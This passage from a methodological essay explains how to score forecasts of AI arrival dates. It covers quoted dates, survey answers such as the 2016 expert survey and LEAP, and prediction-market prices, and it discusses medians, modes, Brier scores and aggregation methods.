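| Mean of the predictions | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

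If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the typical forecast in this collection will be three years too early under Armstrong's rules and four years too late under minPY. The means differ even more, but a few extreme predictions dominate them, and AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless".

The two methods differ most clearly over the phrases "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". For a statement made in 2010, Armstrong's rules give 2110 for "in about". They may give 2060 for "within about", because the phrase can describe a range starting in 2010, and the rule takes the midpoint. AI Impacts doubts that people who choose one phrase over the other disagree by 50 years. It assigns both phrases a minPY of 2110, and also assigns "in about" a maxIY of 2110.

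But minPY can be much too late as an estimate of what someone believes. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who says AI will obviously exist before 3000 and so gets a minPY of 3000. The forecaster in the worked example could say "within 25 years" because they see a 90% chance of it. Their true median is eight years away, but the midpoint rule would put it at 12.5 years and minPY would put it at 25.

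The bounds represent a forecast more faithfully than a single date does, but they are harder to score, because a minPY means only that the probability of AI by that year is at least 50%. If the year passes without AI, the Brier score is between 0.25 and 1. If AI arrives in time, it is between 0 and 0.25. A scorer can therefore tell whether the forecaster did better than a 50% forecast would have, but not by how much.

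### Statements and surveys

AI Impacts also compared the dates in public statements with similar people's survey answers. In three of seven comparisons, the survey median was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade. The likely reason is selection, as in jessicata's collection, because a survey also reaches people who would never have volunteered a prediction.

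The samples were small and the groups were only roughly matched. The true gap could also be larger than it looks, because the survey dates were often people's medians, whereas a minPY taken from a statement can be later than the speaker's median.

This matters when comparing company heads with academics, because the heads' dates mostly come from interviews and the academics' mostly from surveys. Two professions with the same spread of opinion could appear to be years apart. AI Impacts found the gap when typical forecasts were decades away, so it is presumably smaller for forecasts of the next few years. Where possible, it is better to compare statements with statements. Subtracting ten years from a survey answer is not a sound way to make it comparable with a quote.

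### The year in *AI 2027*

The year in the title of *AI 2027* changed meaning while the authors were writing. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the authors began. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The authors kept 2027 because it was still his mode and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The same post suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

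In November 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gained a note in its foreword, in which its authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. People continued to confuse the two. In January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. The Irish Examiner's version of the article puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and superintelligence in 2034. It mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess but still compares it with the new dates.

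AI Futures Project objected that the old date was a mode and the new ones were not. The new dates also came from the model's default settings, which used Lifland's estimates, although the headline was about Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder at that point was late 2029. Comparing each author's median for AGI with the same author's earlier median gives a smaller change:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
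|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Change, reading a bare year as mid-year | About 2½ years later | About 3½ years later |

These are still substantial delays, so the newspapers had the direction right. But an error of this kind can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. The forecaster in the worked example has a mode in mid-2029 and a median at the start of 2034, so a reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would announce a delay of four and a half years. Three months after the articles, AI Futures Project moved its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, which reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay.

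The model produced its default dates by setting every parameter to its median value, so these weren't medians of the arrival distribution either. The group warns that such dates can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs. Suppose a project has two consecutive stages, each with a constant hazard and a median length of two years. The two medians add up to four years, but the median for the whole project is about 4.8 years, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the total long.

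The group has also converted its authors' older statements into medians, which takes a lot of guesswork even when people are coding their own words. They read a year as the middle of that year, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, which the group enters as a median of "something like" 2070. In early 2020 he raised the figure to 40%, which they enter as about 2050, so a change of ten percentage points moved the median 20 years earlier.

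With a constant hazard, the same statements would give medians of about 2061 and 2047. The group's dates imply that the hazard falls after 2040, which is reasonable, but the original statements don't cover later years. Some of the conversions also replace one event with another. An entry for 2020 comes from a remark about the "point of no return", and one for 2023 from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Such substitutions are acceptable in a rough history of someone's views, but a scorer should keep those forecasts separate.

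### Adding a spread to a date

Even when a date is definitely a median, it supplies a probability for only one deadline. A median of mid-2030 means 50% by mid-2030 and leaves the end of 2027 open. If a forecaster gives several quantiles, a scorer can fit a curve through them. With a single date, the width of the curve has to come from somewhere else. In the lognormal model, the probability of arrival within a wait of t is

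F(t) = Φ(ln(t / m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the median wait and σ is the missing width.

One method is to take σ from similar forecasters who published a full range. If someone's 90% date is k times as far away as their median, then σ = ln(k) / 1.28. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder put the median 15 months away and the 90% date 44 months away, which gives a σ of 0.84. The 10% date gives almost the same figure. Brendan Halstead's forecast on the same day was far wider, with a σ of about 1.4 before the median and 1.8 after it.

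Suppose an executive said on that day that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030, and the scorer reads this as a median of mid-2030.

| Deadline | No spread | Kokotajlo's spread | Halstead's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| End of 2035 | 100% | 85% | 69% |

Borrowing another forecaster's range assumes that the executive is about as uncertain as that forecaster, and that uncertainty grows in proportion to the time until the predicted date. Both assumptions are questionable. People who name a single year may do so because they are unusually confident, or because they haven't thought about the range. Borrowing also gives everyone in a group the same confidence, so the scores can show whose dates were better but not who judged their own uncertainty better. A scorer should borrow from the ranges that individuals gave, not from the scatter of dates across people.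 Armstrong and Sotala found gaps of fifty years between experts' dates, but each expert may have been quite sure of their own.

The other method is to fit the spread to past errors. For each earlier forecast that has resolved, the scorer divides the actual wait by the predicted wait and takes the logarithm. σ is the root mean square of these logarithms. If a forecaster predicted waits of 2, 3, 4 and 6 years and the actual waits were 1, 3, 8 and 9 years, the ratios are 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, and σ is 0.53. A new forecast of four years would mean about a 10% chance within two years and a 90% chance within eight.

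This method treats the new milestone as about as hard to predict as the old ones, which is a strong assumption if the old ones were benchmark scores and the new one is AGI. Armstrong and Sotala's data can't supply errors for AGI. Fifteen of their 95 predictions had failed by 2012, but since human-level AI hadn't arrived, nobody could know how large the errors would be. Leaving out milestones that haven't been reached, known as censored milestones, makes the spread of errors too narrow because it excludes the longest delays.

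The scorer should fit the spread using only errors that were known on the issue date, or at least exclude the forecast being scored. Otherwise, a ten-year miss widens the forecaster's spread, which reduces the penalty for that same miss. Even when done properly, this method measures something slightly different from borrowing. It measures how useful the forecaster's dates were to a reader who knew their record, regardless of how confident the forecaster felt.

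### Scoring the date itself

A scorer can avoid inventing a spread by measuring how many years off each date was, but the error measure then has to match what the forecaster meant by the date. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a forecaster should report the mean of their distribution to minimize expected squared error, and the median to minimize expected absolute error. If the forecasters don't know which measure the scorer will use, the scorer may end up ranking them by which statistic they happened to report.

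Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and always reports the true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. Relative error here is the absolute error divided by the forecast, and lower is better in every column.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
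|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician scores best only on squared error. On absolute error the pessimist does slightly better, despite knowing nothing, because the values are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean. If the statistician reported the median, the absolute error would fall to 0.86, lower than either rival's. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a mismatched measure can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" about the quality of forecasts.

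The same thing happens with AI dates. Suppose three people all hold the beliefs in the worked example, but one reports the mode, one the median and one the mean.

| Date reported | Expected absolute error | Expected root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (mid-2029) | 8.9 years | 15.8 years |
| Median (start of 2034) | 7.6 years | 14.0 years |
| Mean (start of 2038) | 8.3 years | 13.4 years |

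The three people know exactly the same things, yet absolute error favors the one who reported the median, and squared error favors the one who reported the mean. The person who reported the mode does worst on both. If academics tend to report medians and company heads tend to report modes, absolute error will make the academics look better informed even if they aren't. Percentage errors are also biased. Dividing the error by the predicted wait favors people who name distant dates, and dividing it by the actual wait favors people who name near ones.

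The matching measure for a deadline penalizes lateness more than earliness. If the milestone is supposed to have a probability α of arriving by a date, the penalty is α for each year it arrives after that date and 1 − α for each year it arrives before. For a 90% date, the penalty for a year late is therefore nine times the penalty for a year early.

No such simple measure exists for the mode. The closest alternative is to count a forecast as correct if the milestone arrives within a fixed time of the forecast date, which rewards naming the middle of the most likely window. Gneiting also discusses a version that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed for predicting how long patients will live, which counts a prediction of two months as correct if the patient dies between one and four months later. This "factor of two" rule suits AI dates fairly well, since a two-year error matters far more in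 a forecast of next year than in a forecast of 2060.

Scoring dates directly has two further problems. While a milestone has not yet happened, a forecast date that has passed can be given only a minimum error, and a date still to come can be given none, so the forecasters who named the earliest years are marked wrong first. The results are also hard to compare fairly with those of forecasters who gave probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score can put both on one scale, but it treats a bare date as a claim of complete certainty. With the beliefs in the worked example, a forecaster who publishes the whole distribution expects a score of 5.7 years, while one who gives only the median expects 7.6, a difference due entirely to the form of the forecast.

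## Turning survey answers into probabilities

Surveys of AI researchers collect both a year and a probability, which quotes and bare dates often don't provide. But a survey usually asks for only three points on each person's arrival distribution, and those points rarely include the date a scorer needs. The scorer has to estimate how likely respondents thought arrival was by that date, then combine answers from hundreds of people who disagree.

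### The 2016 survey

The best-studied case is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some of whose forecasts are old enough to score. It covered 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and ran in May and June 2016. Each researcher was asked about four narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or composing a Top 40 song, picked at random from a list of 32. In the fixed-probability version of the question, respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year version, which went to the other respondents, they estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

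Levermore (2023) scored the survey's fixed-probability answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The word "feasible" makes these forecasts hard to resolve, because a lab may be able to do a task but never do it. Levermore counted a task as feasible at a given date if an AI system had publicly done it no more than a year after that date. The forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey were therefore resolved using what AI had done by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. This rule errs on the side of "no", because labs may keep an achievement private or never attempt the task.

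Levermore took the median answer for each of the three dates and rounded down to the nearest stated probability. If the 50% date had passed but the 90% date hadn't, he entered 50%. If even the 10% date hadn't passed, he entered 10%. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been met, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

| Probability entered | Tasks | Met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
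| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is (6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21.

The first version of the analysis gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then reversed two rulings, deciding that AI could not beat the best StarCraft 2 players but could explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman. This left the number of tasks met at ten. The StarCraft reversal did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The entire increase came from the other task, which the experts had given a 10% chance. Reversing one such ruling changes the average by 0.80 / 32 = 0.025. If Levermore had also ruled that AI could write a high school history essay that would get high grades, which ChatGPT could plausibly do, the score would have been 0.24.

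Both versions also estimate how the experts would have scored if the times they expected for every task had been longer or shorter by a fixed factor. The last column below applies Levermore's stated rounding rule to the dates and rulings in the revised version.

| Experts' dates | First version | Revised version | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
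| As given | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

These figures come from the main text. The first version's summary swaps the two figures for the 1.5-times shifts, and the revised summary gives 0.26 for the later one. The recalculated scores for later dates are lower than Levermore's, apparently because he entered 0% rather than 10% when a shifted 10% date had not arrived. The experts' own dates still score best, but only by about 0.02, and even that depends on the rulings. If the ruling had been that AI had not learned to sort long lists in the way the survey specified, dates 1.2 times later would have scored slightly better than the experts' own, 0.208 against 0.213.

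Levermore concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job. They got the total about right, since their answers implied around nine successes. It is less clear whether they knew which tasks would come first. They probably knew something, because half of the eight tasks they put at 50% or more were met, compared with a quarter of the other 24. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, at random, and got a score of 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' score.

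### Dates between the stated points

Levermore illustrated the rounding with a task that had a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years. These figures match the median answers for writing simple Python code, a task he judged had been met. He entered 10% for year 5.5, but someone who gave those two answers would not expect the chance to stay at 10% for seven years and then jump to 50%. There are at least three other ways to estimate the chance between the two dates.

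Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two points. Year 5.5 is 2.5 years into a seven-year gap, so the probability is 10% + 40% × (2.5 / 7) = 24%.

A log-normal curve (the lopsided distribution also used for single dates) with a median of 10 years and a 10% chance by year 3 has σ = ln(10 / 3) / 1.28 = 0.94. The probability that the event happens within 5.5 years is then Φ(ln(5.5 / 10) / 0.94) = 26%.

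A constant-hazard model requires only the median. If the median is ten years, the chance that the task remains undone halves every ten years, so the probability of success by year 5.5 is 1 − 0.5^(5.5/10) = 32%.

| Rule | Probability at year 5.5 | Brier score if it happened | Brier score if it did not | Average over all 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.213 |
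| Linear interpolation | 24% | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.216 |
| Log-normal | 26% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.218 |
| Constant hazard | 32% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.203 |

The choice of rule matters a lot for a single task but very little over the whole survey. (The last column uses Levermore's rulings, and its linear and log-normal rules pass through all three stated dates.) Levermore worried that rounding down was unfair to the experts. It was unfair on the tasks that were met, but it helped them on the 22 that weren't, and the two effects nearly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if most of the tasks had been met, so a scorer can't assume the rule will matter so little in other surveys.

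The cut-off matters about as much as the rule. Ignoring the one-year allowance in "feasible" and scoring the same rulings against the forecasts for year 6.5 would give 0.23 with rounding down. Most of the increase comes from the video game Angry Birds, where the experts gave a 90% chance of AI beating the best human players within six years.

Linear interpolation or a log-normal curve is a better choice for a main analysis than a constant hazard. The constant hazard gets the lowest score here, but it contradicts one of the survey answers. With a median of 10 years, it implies a 10% chance after only 1.5 years, while the respondents put a 10% chance at 3 years.

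Fitting a standard curve to all three answers can cause the same problem. The survey's main paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined such fits for the 2023 edition of the survey and found that the worst ones matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. If the event did not happen in that time, the respondent's own answer would get a log score of −2.3 and the curve would get −8.5, so scoring the curve would penalise the respondent for confidence they never expressed.

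Adamczewski traces this to the fitting method, which minimized squared differences in probability and so penalized the gap between 90% and 99.98% no more than an equal gap near 50%. He replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every stated point. The combined forecast of all the researchers barely changed, since most of the original fits were acceptable. So the choice of curve matters little when scoring a group, but a scorer who wants to rank individuals should check each fit against the person's answers.

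### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. The median answer to the fixed-probability question was a 50% chance in 40 years. The median answer to the fixed-year question was a 30% chance within 40 years. (AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years, and a typo made the two answers directly comparable.)

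A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give the same point on the arrival distribution however the question was worded. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference must come mainly from the wording rather than the respondents. With a constant hazard, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a median wait of 78 years, so the same population of researchers expected HLMI in either the 2050s or the 2090s, depending on the wording. A regression by Grace and colleagues, which controlled for region, seniority and other factors, found that the fixed-probability question shortened the median wait by roughly 29%.

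AI Impacts reports that fixed-year questions consistently produce later forecasts. The full results mostly support this, although Levermore doubted it after checking ten of the narrow tasks. For 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the three fixed-probability dates was exactly ten years away, so it can be compared directly with the fixed-year answer for ten years. The fixed-year probability was lower for 15 tasks, the same for five and higher for four. Some of the gaps were large. One group gave AI a 90% chance of handling telephone banking as well as human operators within ten years, and the other gave it 40%.

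Part of the reason may be that respondents to the fixed-probability question can say only when the chance will reach 90%, not whether it ever will. Someone who thinks a task may never be feasible has no good way to say so. Respondents can answer 0% to the fixed-year question.

Other wording has even larger effects. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median date for a 50% chance moved from 40 years away to 90. For people who got fixed-year questions, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. Yet machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so occupations ought to come first or at about the same time. (The questions weren't quite identical: in the 2023 edition only the one about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science.)

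Grace and colleagues averaged the fixed-year and fixed-probability results, because the research on forecasting gave no clear guidance on which form was more accurate. This is reasonable if the aim is to produce the best single forecast. For any two probabilities p₁ and p₂,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (p₁ − p₂)² / 4

So the average always scores better than a randomly chosen one of the two. With 50% and 30%, the gain is 0.01 whatever the outcome. But averaging doesn't recover what researchers really believe. If both forms of the question push answers in the same direction, the average is biased too, and nothing in the survey rules that out.

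Averaging the two forms is a bad way to compare groups unless both groups answered them in the same proportions. If academics answered fixed-year questions and company staff answered fixed-probability questions, the staff would look more optimistic even if the two groups had identical views. The scorer should compare answers to the same form, and report separate results where both forms exist.

### The ten-year answers

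Fixed-year answers need no interpolation when the stated year arrives. The survey's ten-year answers fell due in mid-2026, so both question forms can be tested on the same 32 tasks and the same date. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of early December 2026. A test would also be slightly premature under Levermore's reading of "feasible", since anything a lab demonstrates by mid-2027 could still count.

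The rulings will have a strong influence on which form looks better. The ten tasks that Levermore had already ruled met are settled. The scores for all 32 then depend on the other 22:

| Outcome of the other 22 tasks | Fixed-year answers | Fixed-probability answers |
|---|---|---|
| None feasible by mid-2026 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All feasible by mid-2026 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

These figures round the fixed-probability answers as Levermore did. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show how much the result could change. The fixed-year respondents were more skeptical, so their forecasts score better if progress on the remaining tasks was slow and worse if it was fast. A strict grader and a lenient one could easily disagree about which way of asking produces better forecasts. All 32 outcomes also depend on a single decade of AI research, so even an undisputed result would be weak evidence about which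 form works better in general.

### Combining respondents

A group forecast also requires choosing how to combine many people's answers into one number. For example, five researchers might put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%.

| Method | Group forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
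| Median of the probabilities | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The two optimists affect the mean a lot and the median hardly at all. The third method converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. It is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects the mean. Adamczewski finds this method appealing in theory but couldn't use it, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the group's forecast zero, however many people disagree.

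A scorer can also combine dates. The mean date is useless for AI surveys because a few people give enormous numbers. In the 2023 survey, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was hundreds of thousands of years, while the median was 70 years. The median date is much safer, and Adamczewski found that it gives the same result as the median probability. If half the group gives at least a 50% chance by 2060, then 2060 is the median 50% date, and 50% is the median probability for 2060. The two methods agree only when everyone has a full curve of probabilities over time. Levermore took separate medians of the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, so his three points for a task may come from three different people.

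Grace and colleagues instead took the mean of everyone's curves, after including both question forms. This made a big difference for some tasks. Levermore's medians gave 8.5 years until AI could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, and the mean curve gave 17.6 years. On the mean curves, five of the tasks he entered at 50% (folding laundry, StarCraft, sorting lists, quick learning of Atari games and answering factual questions) reach 50% only after his cut-off. A scorer who used the published paper instead of the raw medians would therefore have described the same researchers as noticeably more cautious.

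Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how large these effects are for more distant forecasts. His preferred version takes the median and pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean of probabilities, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
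| Median, tasks and occupations pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Anyone who needs the researchers' probability for 2031 could enter 20% or something far lower, depending on which row they use. The median also makes the group look more certain. It is below the mean for early dates, because most people give those a low probability, and eventually rises above it, because a minority who still give later dates a low probability keep the mean down. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience. He is much more confident that a summary should show how widely people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

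The two methods differ partly in how they treat this disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements with one another each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. A mean of everyone's curves includes both, so it is wider than a typical expert's curve. It is a sensible forecast for an outsider who can't tell which experts to trust, but a poor description of how sure each expert is.

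Averaging also improves the score. For a yes-or-no question,

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean forecast + variance of their forecasts

If the milestone in the example doesn't happen, the five researchers score 0.19 on average, while their mean forecast scores 0.08. Comparing that 0.08 with a single company head's score wouldn't show that researchers are better forecasters, because much of the advantage comes from averaging five forecasts. A fairer comparison would use the average score of the individual researchers, or combine several company heads' forecasts by the same method. Levermore's 0.21 is likewise the score of a crowd's median forecast, and the typical researcher in the survey may well have done worse.

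### A vote share reported as a probability

Even a careful survey team can misreport the quantity it asked for. The first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, in November 2025 presented a predicted vote share as a probability. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The survey had asked experts "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match.

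Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, using an election as an analogy. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, which might be 90%. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how far apart the possible answers could be. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. There are then at least three reasonable numbers to report:

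| Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 23% |
| Mean expected vote share (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%) | 36% |
| Median expected vote share | 20% |

The panel's rules scored this question by squared error, which rewards reporting the mean, so an expert who understood the rules would have answered 36%, but we don't know how many experts understood them. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster who took part later said he had misread it. titotal notes that even the report's footnote described a different question, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If the people who wrote the survey confused the three quantities, many respondents probably did too.

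The institute accepted the criticism. By December 2, 2025, it had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but some of the experts may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress, and rewording the report can't correct that. The team maintained that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest.

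In a separate dispute about the choice of scenarios, Bouchard argued that even the "slow" one assumed a great deal of progress and might have made faster progress seem more normal. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed, however, that the report should have described the results in terms of which scenario "best matches" reality, because a panelist who expected almost no progress would still have had to choose "slow".

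The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's opinion, since it can score forecasts of a vote and reward accuracy. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability of each scenario, which can't be scored, and their probability that the scenario will be the panel's most common choice, which can. The panel's 2026 question about AGI is closer to the second, since it asks for the probability of a majority verdict.

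After the 2030 vote, a scorer should treat the 23% as a forecast of the vote share and measure how far it was from the actual share. If 60% of the panelists choose "rapid", the average expert was off by 37 percentage points. Treating 23% as the probability of a "yes" would instead score the panelists on a question they weren't asked, and give a Brier score of 0.59.

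## Reading probabilities from market prices and crowd forecasts

Prediction market prices look like probabilities, but a scorer may still need to convert them. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "yes" trades at 32 cents, a trader who sees a 40% chance expects to make 8 cents by buying it, while one who sees a 20% chance expects to make 12 cents by buying "no" at 68 cents. The price settles where the two sides balance, which needn't be at the traders' average belief.

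### Prices and beliefs

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed a market whose traders care only about expected profit and so put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price p, a dollar buys 1/p "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − p) "no" contracts. Each "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances only when a fraction p of the money is on "yes". The price therefore equals the share of the money bet by traders who think the probability is above p, but it doesn't show how far above p they think it is.

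At a price of 32 cents, 32% of the money belongs to people who think the event is more than 32% likely. The average belief is lowest if these people all believe barely more than 32% and everyone else believes 0%, which gives 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. It is highest if they are all certain the event will happen and everyone else believes just under 32%, which gives about 54%. In general, the average lies between p² and 2p − p², so a price of 50 cents is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%.

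Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that this result depends on traders betting everything they have. If traders instead maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of a cautious investor, they bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. If traders are more or less cautious than this, and their beliefs span ten percentage points, the price is typically within about one point of the average. The difference is larger when traders disagree more and when the price is near $0 or $1.

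Disagreement about AI is often much wider than ten points, as it was in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If traders disagree as much as those researchers did, the one-point figure is too low.

The average belief may not matter for scoring, though. In Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an economist described Manski's paper as something of a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict well. A scorer can treat the market as a single forecaster and score the price as its forecast. But Manski's objection applies if the scorer wants to say that traders are more optimistic about AI than academics, because that comparison requires the average belief.

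### Spreads, fees and thin markets

Markets usually have two prices, one for buying and one for selling. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange. Six days before the release of the April 2025 inflation figures, "yes" on a rate above 0.3% cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72. Buying "no" at 72 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 28, so the market's probability was between 28% and 32%. Kalshi displayed 28% because the last trade was at 28 cents. The midpoint, 30%, is a better default, since the last trade only shows which of the two prices someone accepted.

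Fees widen the gap. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract. For the inflation contract, the fee was about 1.5 cents on either side, so a trader whose probability estimate was between 26.6% and 33.5% had no reason to accept either offer.

Prices can also be based on very little money. Only $33.60 of "yes" contracts were on sale at 32 cents, although over $3,000 more were available at 33. The median contract in the study attracted about $9,000 in total, even after the economists had dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents. A scorer should set a similar cut-off before looking at outcomes and report how many AI contracts it removes. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee an unbiased price, however. The economists divided the contracts into five equal groups by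 trading volume and found biased prices in every group.

### The bias in unlikely outcomes

The main bias in market prices is the favorite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and contracts on likely ones cost too little. On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

That loss makes the forecasts sound worse than they were. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses buyers 40% on average, but as a forecast it is off by two percentage points, which adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

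The size of the bias, and even its direction, can depend on what the analyst counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on a blockchain. They calculated the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways:

| Equal weight for each | Return |
|---|---|
| Dollar spent | −19.3% |
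| Contract | −6.3% |
| Event, after grouping related contracts | +4.1% |

The sign changes because events with many contracts, such as an election with a long list of candidates, tended to give worse returns on cheap contracts. The dollar-weighted figure is also imprecise enough that the true value could be zero. Among technology contracts, the result again depended on the weighting. Scoring AI forecasts involves the same choice of weighting. A dozen contracts on AGI by different deadlines all concern one event, so counting each contract separately lets that event dominate the average.

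Prices far from resolution have a more consistent bias towards 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting

ln[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the price and q is how often events at that price happened. A slope b of 1 means that prices need no stretching, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%. Setting a to zero, the Kalshi slopes imply these probabilities for a contract at 70 cents:

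| Subject | One to two days before resolution | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 74% | 76% |
| Weather | 69% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

AI isn't among the subjects, and they differ too much for a scorer to confidently apply another subject's correction to it. Correcting the prices makes sense for someone who wants the best available probability, but in a contest between traders and academics, it unfairly credits the traders with a correction they didn't make. A scorer should use raw prices in the main comparison, or correct both groups' forecasts in the same way, using only contracts that had resolved by the issue date.

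### The cost of waiting

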